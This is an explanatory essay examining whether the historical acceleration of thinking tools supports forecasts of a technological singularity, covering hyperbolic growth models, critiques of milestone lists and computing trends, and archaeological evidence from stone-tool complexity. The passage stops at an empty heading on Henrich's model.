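# The long-run growth of human-enhancing technology and whether it points to a singularity

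## What accelerating progress means and what the claim says

Human-enhancing technology includes all the tools that extend what people can do. One kind, the cognition-enhancing tool, is an artefact or technique that helps people remember, work out, communicate or discover more. Writing preserves what people would forget, numerals let them do long calculations on a page, printing brings one argument to thousands of readers, and computers do sums and searches too large for any team of clerks. Inventing draws on all of these abilities, so a better tool for thinking should make the next tool easier to invent. Some economists, computer scientists and futurists think this loop has sped up progress over thousands of years, and some of them expect it to end in a burst of growth that they call a singularity.

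Spoken language is probably the oldest such tool. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) suggests that before language, an improvement to the handaxe may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever made it. With language, ideas could pass between strangers, and the printing press and the World Wide Web later let them travel faster still. Engelbart, who pioneered interactive computing, called this use of machines "augmenting" people, as opposed to automating their work (*Improving Our Ability to Improve*, 2003).

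Ploughs and steam engines, by contrast, add food or muscle power, and they help inventors only indirectly, by feeding more of them or freeing their time. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) recounts the economist Simon Kuznets's 1960 argument that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use. Population growth alone could therefore speed up progress, so acceleration doesn't by itself show that the tools of thought have improved.

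### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, such as 2% a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. For small growth rates, the doubling time is close to 70 divided by the percentage, or about 35 years at 2% and 70 years at 1%.

A constant growth rate produces exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. The everyday use of "exponential" to mean "faster and faster" is right in absolute terms, since 2% of a large economy is more than 2% of a small one. The historical claim about tools is stronger. It holds that the growth rate itself has risen, so that doublings come sooner and sooner, which is called superexponential growth. Gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019. Roodman says that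 a doubling that quick was unthinkable in the Middle Ages, and that the earliest ones surely took millennia.

### The growth equation

One equation covers most of the cases:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of whatever is growing (a population, an economy, a stock of know-how) and dy/dt is the amount it gains per year. The constant s is the growth rate when y equals 1. B is the scale effect, the exponent that determines how the growth rate changes with size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is s at every size. If B is 1, a system twice as large grows at twice the rate. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as the system gets bigger, and B = −1 gives linear growth, which adds the same amount every year.

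Roodman takes his explanation of why size would affect the growth rate from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted this equation to world population. Exponential growth requires no contact between the parts of a system. Two populations that each grow at 1% a year still grow at 1% when counted together. But once people copy one another's inventions, which raises B, or compete for the same land, which lowers it, the number of people within reach of each other affects the rate.

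For a starting value of 1 and a B other than 0, the solution is

y = (1 − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is above 0, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(s·B), when y becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and that date is its finite-time singularity. The table shows the equation's results for s = 1% a year and includes a double-exponential curve, which follows a slightly different rule.

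| Kind of growth | Yearly growth rate at size y | First four doublings, in years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (B = −1) | 1% ÷ y | 100, 200, 400, 800 | never |
| Exponential (B = 0) | 1% | 69, 69, 69, 69 | never |
| Double-exponential | 1% × (1 + ln y) | 53, 34, 26, 20 | never |
| Hyperbolic (B = 0.5) | 1% × √y | 59, 41, 29, 21 | year 200 |
| Hyperbolic (B = 1) | 1% × y | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 | year 100 |

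With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and with B = 0.5, about 71% as long. Intervals that shrink by a fixed fraction add up to a finite total (50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on comes to 100), so infinitely many doublings fit in before a fixed date. There is little warning as that date nears. With B = 0.5, the quantity has reached only 4 by year 100, compared with 2.7 for steady growth at 1%, but it reaches 100 in year 180 and 10,000 in year 198.

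The double-exponential curve is easy to confuse with a hyperbolic one. Its growth rate rises with the logarithm of size, so each doubling adds a fixed amount to the rate instead of multiplying it. Its doublings also get shorter, but by a smaller proportion each time. The hundredth still takes about a year, while the hundredth doubling of the B = 0.5 curve takes a few millionths of a second. Over the first four doublings, though, the double-exponential curve is ahead, reaching 16 in year 133 while the hyperbolic curve gets there in year 150. It would be hard to tell which of the two had produced a rough historical series that spans a handful of doublings.

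The assumptions that separate them are also similar. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, shows that a growth rate proportional to one plus the logarithm of size gives a double exponential, while squaring that logarithm gives a finite-time singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil defended the double exponential. He argued that the value of a network such as the Internet to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, and he doubted anything faster because he found infinite information implausible. Sandberg was not satisfied with one of Kurzweil's models, in which computing resources grow exponentially regardless of how much is known. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, as it plausibly would, the model would again produce a finite-time singularity.

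### Where the acceleration comes from

Growth does not accelerate just because output feeds further output. Roodman uses an example in round numbers to show what else is needed. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over each generation, people reinvest enough to increase each stock by the economy's annual output at the start of that generation.

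Suppose first that technology never improves. Labour, capital and skills double in the first generation, so output doubles from 1 to 2. Each stock then gains 2 units and reaches 4, which doubles output again to 4. This feedback between output and the stocks produces exponential growth. Now suppose technology grows in the same way as the other stocks. In the first generation, inputs double and each yields twice as much, so output quadruples to 4. In the next, each stock gains 4 units and goes from 2 to 6. Inputs and technology have both tripled, so output rises ninefold to 36.

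Technology has this effect because any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a drill, so a single discovery can raise the output of the whole economy. The example assumes that a unit of research always produces a unit of technology, however much technology already exists. If discoveries get harder as they accumulate, the acceleration weakens, and past some point it disappears.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

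Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Three of them matter for the historical question, and they make quite different claims.

An early use of the word "singularity" appears in Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam does not mention thinking machines, give a date or offer an equation. Von Neumann's published concern was more practical. He wrote in *Can We Survive Technology?* that the accelerating industrial revolution had used up the geographical and political room that had kept it safe.

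*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though many writers date it to 1965) introduces the idea of a machine that designs machines. Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

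Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, attached the word "singularity" to this idea. A mathematician and science fiction writer, he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann's remark was about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea. His routes to it included computers that wake up, large networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than building artificial intelligence, so his forecast directly includes cognition-enhancing tools. If the forecast failed, he expected that computer hardware would stop improving because people could not automate its design.

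The remaining meaning of "singularity" is mathematical. It is the date at which a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. The curve can be useful even if output never does. Sandberg compares it to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of a theory's range without discrediting it elsewhere. Roodman adds that output could never become infinite because inventions take time to spread, and a process that moves in steps of finite length can only produce finite numbers, however large. Output may also start falling before the predicted date. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy depletes, his simulated explosion ended in a collapse. A finite-time singularity means that the model must fail before that date, but doesn't by itself show what happens instead.

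Yudkowsky (2013) insists in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a speed-up of the economy is a separate claim from an intelligence explosion. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which firms can run software copies of human brains. The world economy then doubles in months, though no mind in the model is smarter than the smartest human. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean very fast AI progress caused by AI systems building better AI systems. They note that such an explosion could also happen without acceleration, if machines took over the research, worked much faster than people, and then kept to that new pace.

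People who combine these ideas can make forecasts that contradict themselves. An essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies advanced AI, gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the long-standing trend of improvement in computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to describe the year 2099. If those machines set off an intelligence explosion, progress will outpace the old trend. And if no human can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, the description has no basis. In what follows, "technological singularity" means a supposed future period of change so fast that present ways of forecasting fail, usually because machines exceed human intelligence, and "finite-time singularity" means only the mathematical date.

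### The claim as four premises

Put in order, the argument from past tools to a future explosion has four steps:

1. Cognition-enhancing tools improve the making of tools, including further tools of their own kind.
2. This feedback has raised growth rates over the long run.
3. The feedback will persist, or return after a pause.
4. Growth will therefore become explosive.

To test a claim of "explosive" growth, we need to put a number on it. In its work on AI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has used growth in gross world product of 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. The world economy would then double about every two and a half to four years. This threshold is demanding, but the definition doesn't require infinite growth or a superhuman mind.

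Researchers can study whether tools for thinking help people make tools by using archaeological remains, laboratory experiments in which know-how passes from one group to the next, and cases where some places got printing or libraries before others. This evidence can come close to showing cause and effect, but it covers only particular tools in particular settings. A printing press that made a city more inventive may also have provided a one-time gain without a lasting rise in the growth rate.

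By contrast, long series such as lists of milestones, performance records of single technologies and estimates of population and output can show whether growth sped up and whether it did so smoothly or in jumps, but they are poor at showing why. For example, a population series would look much the same whether Kuznets's extra geniuses or better tools for thinking had sped up growth.

The argument includes the words "or return after a pause" because the recent record fits poorly with continuous acceleration. According to Roodman, output per person in the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, has grown at a remarkably steady rate since 1820, averaging about 1.7% a year. Evidence on whether the feedback is fading or picking up again includes counts of patents and papers, measures of how much improvement a given research effort produces, and studies of how AI tools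 now affect researchers' work.

The last step depends on the size of B. Feedback could continue forever and still produce only steady exponential growth. We can use growth models to work out what would raise the scale effect above zero and keep it there. Davidson and colleagues state the condition for AI research in measurable terms, saying that progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to the loop more than doubles its output. Earlier attempts to build self-improving tools offer a more direct comparison, though a small one.

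Yudkowsky raises a serious objection to using history as evidence about an intelligence explosion. He argues that people used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further progress, but could not use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI system could improve its own equivalents of all these, so he expects its growth curve to be far steeper than any in the human record. If he is right, past progress is weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, whether that progress was steady or accelerating. Sandberg also doubts that long-run historical data can support or refute an intelligence explosion. Such data are much more relevant to the economic claim that growth rates have risen with scale and could do so again.

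## Lists of milestones and performance records of single technologies

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of evolution, first biological and then technological, supplies the methods for building the next stage, which therefore arrives sooner. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in improving a technology such as computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. His evidence is lists of major events, which seem to come closer together towards the present, and performance records for single technologies, especially computers.

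In 2001 Kurzweil thought that the rate of "paradigm shifts", his term for fundamental changes of method, was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A constant ten-year doubling time would give about 15,000, but he also expected the doubling time to shorten. His account of the past implies that it had already been shortening. If a shift took three years in 2000 and the rate had always doubled every ten years, a shift would have taken about 3,000 years in 1900, but Kurzweil thinks it took only a century or two as early as the year 1000. Any such claim depends on finding something to count, because progress has no standard unit.

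### How the compilers chose their events

Kurzweil's best-known chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the time by ten. Critics accused him of picking events that fit the line. Kurzweil (2006) answered with fourteen lists of milestones, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and lists from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He said most of the compilers had not been writing about acceleration.

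One version of the chart uses data from Theodore Modis, a forecaster who studies growth curves. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he pooled 302 dates from thirteen lists and reduced them to 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He sorted the dates into time buckets that get longer further back, chose their lengths so that each contained one cluster of events, and took the peak of each cluster as a milestone. This builds part of the result into the data. If every bucket holds one milestone and the buckets lengthen in proportion to their age, the gaps between milestones will lengthen in much the same way.

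Modis wanted to measure how fast the world was becoming more complex. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the gap before the next milestone, and assumed all his milestones were equally important. The added complexity is then a constant divided by the gap. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by a 500-year gap, whatever the two events were. His complexity curve therefore contains no information beyond the dates.

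The most recent dates are the least independent. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format made the timing imprecise. Modis added his own list partly to fill that gap.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the number of transitions per year, which is simply one divided by the gap. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, treated both lists in this way and fitted the curve

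y = C / (t* − t)

Here y is the number of transitions per year, t is the calendar year and t* is the year in which the curve becomes infinite. The best fit had C = 2.05 and t* = 2029 for Modis's list, and C = 1.89 and t* = 2027 for Panov's. R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, was 0.999 for both lists. The curve describes hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of B = 1. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil, who calls the pattern exponential, had drawn a curve with a finite-time singularity without noticing it.

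Narrower lists give similar results. A hyperbola also fits a series of technological transitions over the past 40,000 years, with an R² of 0.99. It becomes infinite in 2018 if the series contains only past events, and around 2106 if it also includes transitions its compilers expect in the coming decades. Another chart covers only forms of memory, from self-replicating molecules 3.5 billion years ago to Internet applications, and so comes closest to a history of cognition-enhancing tools. It plots the time each form takes to spread information against the form's age, and gives a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. This is a power law, though the chart's maker calls it doubly exponential, and the delay reaches zero at the date from which the ages are counted.

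*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, arranges historical milestones by repeatedly halving the time left until 2040, measured in human lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128, and writing at 64. The Renaissance and European printing fall at eight lifetimes, the first commercial computers at one, and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. Schmidhuber allows each date an error of about 10%. He also warns readers to be skeptical of the list, since he was born in 1963, wants to see the convergence himself, and suspects that this may help him find patterns that suit him.

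### What a list shows if nothing has sped up

A list of milestones can appear to show acceleration simply because its compiler gave equal space to time spans of very unequal length. Suppose the compiler lists five events between a million and 100,000 years ago, five between 100,000 and 10,000, and so on down to a century ago. The average gaps are then 180,000, 18,000, 1,800 and 180 years, so events seem to come ten times faster at each step. Schmidhuber suspects that both individual memory and history books work this way. What happened between two and four lifetimes ago may get about as much room as what happened between four and eight.

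This null case reproduces both the general shape of the published curves and their constants. If a list has three events per tenfold span, evenly spaced in proportion, each gap is 54% of the age of the event that opens it, so the number of transitions per year is about 1.9 divided by the age. Modis's list, as Korotayev used it, has 27 milestones over a little more than nine tenfold spans, or about three per span, and Korotayev's constant for it is 2.05. He was most impressed that the rate in both lists was almost exactly inversely proportional to the time remaining, but any list with equal coverage of each tenfold span must give that result.

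The high R² is also weaker evidence than it appears. Rates in Modis's list vary over about eight powers of ten, so R² would still be about 0.98 if the gaps typically missed the curve by a factor of two. An R² of 0.999 does mean that the gaps are very regular in proportion to their age, but Modis's buckets, with one cluster in each, would tend to make them regular. Panov's list is just as regular, and Korotayev reports no such buckets behind it, but a compiler who divides the past into eras of comparable importance could produce the same regularity unintentionally.

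A limitation of Kurzweil's chart is that the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, because the next event on the list is also in the past. Every point therefore lies below the diagonal. A point can fall far below it only if the compiler lists two ancient events that happened close together relative to their age. Someone who lists the invention of agriculture is unlikely to choose a next turning point from only fifty years later.

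If memory produces the pattern, the date of the implied singularity should depend on when the compiler made the list. A list counted back from the present should give a curve that becomes infinite at about the present. The date may fall a few decades later if the compiler hesitates to name very recent milestones, since that leaves a wide gap at the end of the list. Modis counted back from 2000 and placed no milestones between 50 and 5 years before then, and the fitted date was 2029. The table compares this with other calculations, including one by Sergey Grinchenko, the earliest Korotayev knows of.

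| List | When compiled | Year in which the intervals shrink to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Modis, in Korotayev's fit | 2002–2003 | 2029 |
| Panov, in his own calculation | 2003–2005 | 2004 |
| Panov, in Korotayev's fit | 2003–2005 | 2027 |
| Schmidhuber | mid-2000s | 2040 |

All these dates fall within about four decades of when the lists were compiled. Panov's list gives either 2004 or 2027, depending on the fitting method. The pattern fits the memory explanation but is only weak evidence for it. The compilers all worked within a few years of one another, so a real acceleration towards the 2020s or 2030s would give similar dates.

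Cutting the recent events from a modern list wouldn't show whether the acceleration is an illusion either, since the compiler would still have chosen the older events from a modern point of view. A better test would be to compare modern lists with ones that people drew up in, say, 1500 or 1800. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who might have noted printing in Europe around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the events would converge around 1540. The historian is invented and the list has only three entries, so the example shows how the illusion could arise but doesn't prove that it did. Von Neumann, however, really did have this impression well before the Internet, when he remarked on an approaching singularity.

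### How the compilers reply

Kurzweil used lists compiled by other people, which answers the charge that he picked events to fit his trend line. But Schmidhuber notes that the historians he used are all contemporary and presumably subject to a similar bias.

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts when he first saw the work of Modis and Panov, and that he still has many complaints about their choice of events and dates. He changed his mind because they had worked independently and shared no sources, yet their lists gave almost the same equation. The lists also differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

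The two lists disagree about which events mattered but agree about how far apart they should be. Korotayev takes this as evidence of a law that shows through two imperfect samples. But a shared habit of listing would produce the same result, and everyone who looks back from around 2000 may see recent centuries in finer detail. Independent sources don't reduce that risk, though they do make it less likely that one author's preferences created the pattern.

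Korotayev has a better argument that doesn't depend on the lists. The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 has the same form, with a singularity in late 2026. Population figures, unlike milestones, aren't chosen for their importance, and the date was published four decades before Modis and Panov started. But population growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s, and Korotayev expects technology to do the same. He therefore accepts that change accelerated in the past, but interprets the singularity date as a turning point after which it slows. He thinks the slowdown has already begun.

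Most others who calculated such dates agree with him about the future. Grinchenko interprets the years after 1981 as a period of deceleration, and Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) also finds that development in the universe slowed for the first few billion years after the Big Bang. This counts against Modis's 2002 assumption that a single law of acceleration holds throughout cosmic history.

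Modis raised the memory objection himself in a 2012 book chapter. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook among his milestones, because it was as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was, and suggested that fading memory alone might explain the crowding of his milestones.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the passage and replies to it. He argues that if one picks only a handful of supremely important events over 700,000 years, their importance should remain clear over time. His curve also depends mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance on, and he thinks it unlikely that people have forgotten anything of that rank in so short a period. He also doesn't expect many unrecognised milestones among recent events, since people saw the importance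 of the Internet and AI at once.

This is a fair reply about forgetting, but it doesn't settle how to group events. Modis's "modern physics" milestone includes electricity, the telephone, radio, the automobile and the aeroplane. It represents a cluster of 19 events and has the widest spread of any in his data. Splitting it in two would make change around 1900 look faster, while merging it with nuclear energy and the transistor would make change look slower. The early dates also differ between lists. In the list that Kurzweil used, *Homo sapiens* emerges 555,000 years ago and people domesticate fire 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) places fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago.

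Modis's forecasts offer a rare chance to check a milestone curve against later events. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. The logistic fit somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and it placed the fastest growth of complexity around 1990. The exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. About twenty years later, Modis reported in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three had appeared and that the logistic predicted the next milestone around 2033.

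Modis has since accepted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, 28 years after the Internet milestone of 1995. The exponential forecast had predicted a gap of 13 years and the logistic forecast a gap of 38. His 2026 table adds big data and social media to the AI entry, despite his earlier doubts about Facebook. The failure of the exponential forecast is still informative, because Modis published it in advance. But he also decided what counted as a milestone, and someone who had accepted social media or the smartphone at the time would have scored the forecasts differently.

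His conclusions have also changed. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* had complexity growing fastest around 1990, and *The Singularity in Big History* cites a 2020 work of his for the view that there is no pattern at all. In 2025 he returned to a bell-shaped curve, which now peaks at about the present and puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. He based it on 14 milestones from human history, and the raw data included 25 suggestions from ChatGPT. He says the trend is purely exponential until the Renaissance, so the evidence for a peak comes from a few points at the end. If people are slow to agree on the latest milestones, the last gap will look too long and growth will seem to slow. Milestone lists are therefore weak evidence for a slowdown, as well as for an explosion.

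Personal experience is no better as evidence. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, claims that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw far more change than he had. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Nordmann, a philosopher born in 1956, counted mainly the information age and the birth-control pill. One reader of the article set out to confirm his view but ended up with a very long list of changes since 1957. Nordmann also reports that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in his grandmother's lifetime, which is the only measured quantity he gives and is more useful than either list.

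### Moore's law, Wright's law and S-curves

Performance records avoid the problem of choosing events. They track one quantity, such as calculations per second for a given price, and anyone with the same data can compute its growth rate. The best-known example is Moore's law. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, then chairman of the chip maker Intel, noted that manufacturers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months, which is exponential growth of about 41% a year. The trend was also partly a target. Nordmann points out that chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it.

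Wright's law relates progress to experience instead of time. Named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, it gives the cost of a unit as

cost = a × Q^(−w)

where Q is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, and a and w are constants. If w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% each time Q doubles. Suppose that Q doubles every three years. The cost then falls by 20% every three years, and a chart against time would show the same steady exponential decline as Moore's law. If the industry expands until Q doubles every year, the cost falls by 20% a year. The record now shows acceleration, although each doubling of experience teaches manufacturers no more than before. To tell the two laws apart, one needs a period in which production sped up or stalled.

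No single technique improves forever, and an S-curve describes how improvement runs out. On a logistic S-curve with a ceiling M, the growth rate at level y is

growth rate = r × (1 − y/M)

where r is the initial rate. While y is small, growth is almost exponential. The rate has halved by the time y is halfway to the ceiling, and it then falls towards zero. Data from the early part of the curve reveal very little about M, because at that stage the ceiling hardly affects growth. Modis applies this curve to the whole of human history and expects decline, whereas Kurzweil applies it to each technique separately and expects continued growth.

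Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. By his count, computing went through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before integrated circuits, so Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

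A chain of S-curves can produce exponential growth, but only under particular conditions. If each paradigm raises the ceiling about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, and a new one arrives every 20 years, performance doubles every two years on average. For growth to accelerate, new paradigms must come more often or raise the ceiling by more each time. Kurzweil expects a successor to arrive in time because this has happened at least four times in computing, but a few successes in one unusually successful technology are weak evidence for a law about technology in general.

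He does claim that growth accelerated within computing. From a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers, he found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. If this is right, it is his best evidence of superexponential growth, because it rests on measured performance. But machines often become famous because they were exceptional, and 49 of them over a century leave long stretches with few data points.

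The model he offers for this speed-up is simple enough to check. Let V be computing power per dollar and W be knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Better computers then help to design better computers, and the result is ordinary exponential growth:

dW/dt = k·W

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the amount that people spend on computing, and lets it grow exponentially at its own rate g:

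dW/dt = k·N·W, with N = e^(g·t)

The growth rate of W is now k·e^(g·t), which rises without limit, and W follows a double exponential. All the acceleration, which Kurzweil's law credits to feedback, comes from the extra spending that the model assumes. Sandberg objected to this assumption. If spending levels off, the model returns to steady exponential growth, however good the tools for designing computers have become. The accelerating progress in computing could thus reflect a growing industry and research effort as much as tools that improve tools.

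Kurzweil's fitted curve for the machines has a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. If the curve is extended, the doubling time falls to eleven months by 2023 and eight months by 2049. Kurzweil used the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. From 2000 on, he switched to counting the simpler calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper. This made the predicted dates about six years earlier.

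Thresholds like these are necessary because an exponential curve has no special date. Where the curve seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the chart, and a longer time axis moves the bend to a later year. Kurzweil's description of the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth therefore does not identify a date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated claims that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything that a person can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. These dates depend on what it takes to match or extend a mind, and Kurzweil says that enough computing power is necessary for this but not sufficient.

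### From one technology to the whole

Even a perfect record of exponential improvement would not show that progress was speeding up. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity* describes most growth in areas such as wealth, productivity and information processing as exponential, and takes the constant doubling time as a sign that the mechanism behind the growth is stable. With a constant doubling time, B is zero, so there would be no finite-time singularity even if every technology improved this way.

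The technologies in such charts are also selected. People keep long performance records for things that improved a great deal, and few would chart a tool that has hardly changed in a century. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking and says that plenty of technologies have broken his law. A reader reasonably objected that the charge is of little use without examples, but the burden of proof lies with the person who claims a law. To support the law, one would have to choose the technologies before looking at their growth rates and include those that stalled.

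Nordmann objects in particular to applying Moore's law to other fields. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain–machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected such communication to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the speed was limited by the intense concentration users needed for every bit, and that faster electronics would not remove this limit. No one could have worked out where the limit lay from two measurements four years apart.

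Such bottlenecks also explain why rapid gains in one technology may barely speed up the whole process. Imagine a research project that takes 100 hours, of which 10 are computing and 90 are work at the bench. If computers double in speed every year, the project takes 95 hours after one year and 92.5 after two, but never less than 90. After ten years, computing is about a thousand times faster, but the project is only about 11% faster. The project would speed up more if researchers could replace bench work with simulation, because computers would then do more of the job. A performance record for computers cannot show which case applies, because it contains no information about the bench work.

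## Archaeology, historical databases and experiments on how know-how accumulates

Stone tools span 3.3 million years, compared with little more than a century for charts of computer performance. Archaeologists can compare the tools by counting the steps in making each one, so they don't first have to decide which inventions mattered. The counts are evidence about cumulative culture, which is know-how built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Many animals learn habits from one another, but *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* reserves the word "cumulative" for cultures in which new techniques build on older ones. Researchers compare this accumulation to a ratchet, and without it the feedback loop in which tools help people make better tools could hardly have started.

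### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted procedural units. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* defines these as manufacturing steps that don't overlap and that each contribute something distinct to the finished tool. Paige and Perreault's study covered 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*.

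To learn how long a sequence can get without cumulative culture, the researchers also looked at the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, inexperienced people's attempts to knap stone, and the results of striking stone at random. These baselines took between one and six steps. The table combines the ranges in ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) with those in Scientific American.

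| Period | Steps per tool | Compared with the baselines (1–6 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 | within the range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | up to three times the highest baseline |

Toolmaking stayed close to the baselines for about 2.7 million years, more than 80% of the record. Paige and Perreault found a significant difference from them only after about 600,000 years ago, and concluded that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by then at the latest. This reliance may have begun earlier, since a parent can also teach a child to make a simple tool.

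The ranges give rough growth rates. If the longest sequences grew from 4 steps to 7 over the middle period, their length doubled about every 1.5 million years. If they then grew from 7 steps to 18 over the last 600,000 years, their length doubled about every 440,000 years. The shorter doubling time suggests superexponential growth, but the estimate rests on three maximums, and the maximum of a sample tends to rise with the number of tools in it. The ranges also don't show when the 18-step tools appeared, and if they appeared early in the last period, growth surged and then stopped.

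Paige, one of the same researchers, had reached a much earlier date in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022). He compared 1,197 assemblages, or groups of tools found together, with primate tools and random flaking. He concluded that toolmakers had passed what random flaking could achieve by about two million years ago, 1.4 million years before the date in the 2024 study, whose baselines also included inexperienced human knappers. Paige also used a statistical model and simulations to look for the point when accumulation sped up, and the best-supported dates fell within the last million years. He warned that this result was probably sensitive to wrongly dated sites, errors in measuring technology and the large share of recent sites in the sample.

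Dating errors matter even more for the beginning of the record. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the spacing of known sites to estimate when toolmaking began. Sites of the Oldowan, an early stone-tool tradition, give a date between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Adding one older site, Lomekwi 3, moves the estimated origin of flaked tools to 3.89 million years ago. The paper calls these figures over-precise, given the errors in dating the sites.

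The record is also incomplete because wood, hide and fibre rarely survive. ASU News mentions wooden structures from the Middle Pleistocene, the period when the step counts rose. Their builders shaped logs with stone blades fixed to handles, and counting only the steps needed to make the blades leaves out the carpentry.

Even with a perfect record, researchers could disagree about what complexity is. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, count levels of dependence between actions, not the number of actions. By this measure, striking a flake has four nested levels in the Oldowan and six in the later Acheulean, although the later method adds only one element, the preparation of the striking surface. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that the usual evidence does not show technology becoming more complex. One study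 that researchers cite as evidence of growing complexity counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields and found that they multiplied from the scientific revolution onwards. More contributions per century would mean faster progress by one measure, but each could be as simple as before.

### Henrich's model of imperfect copying

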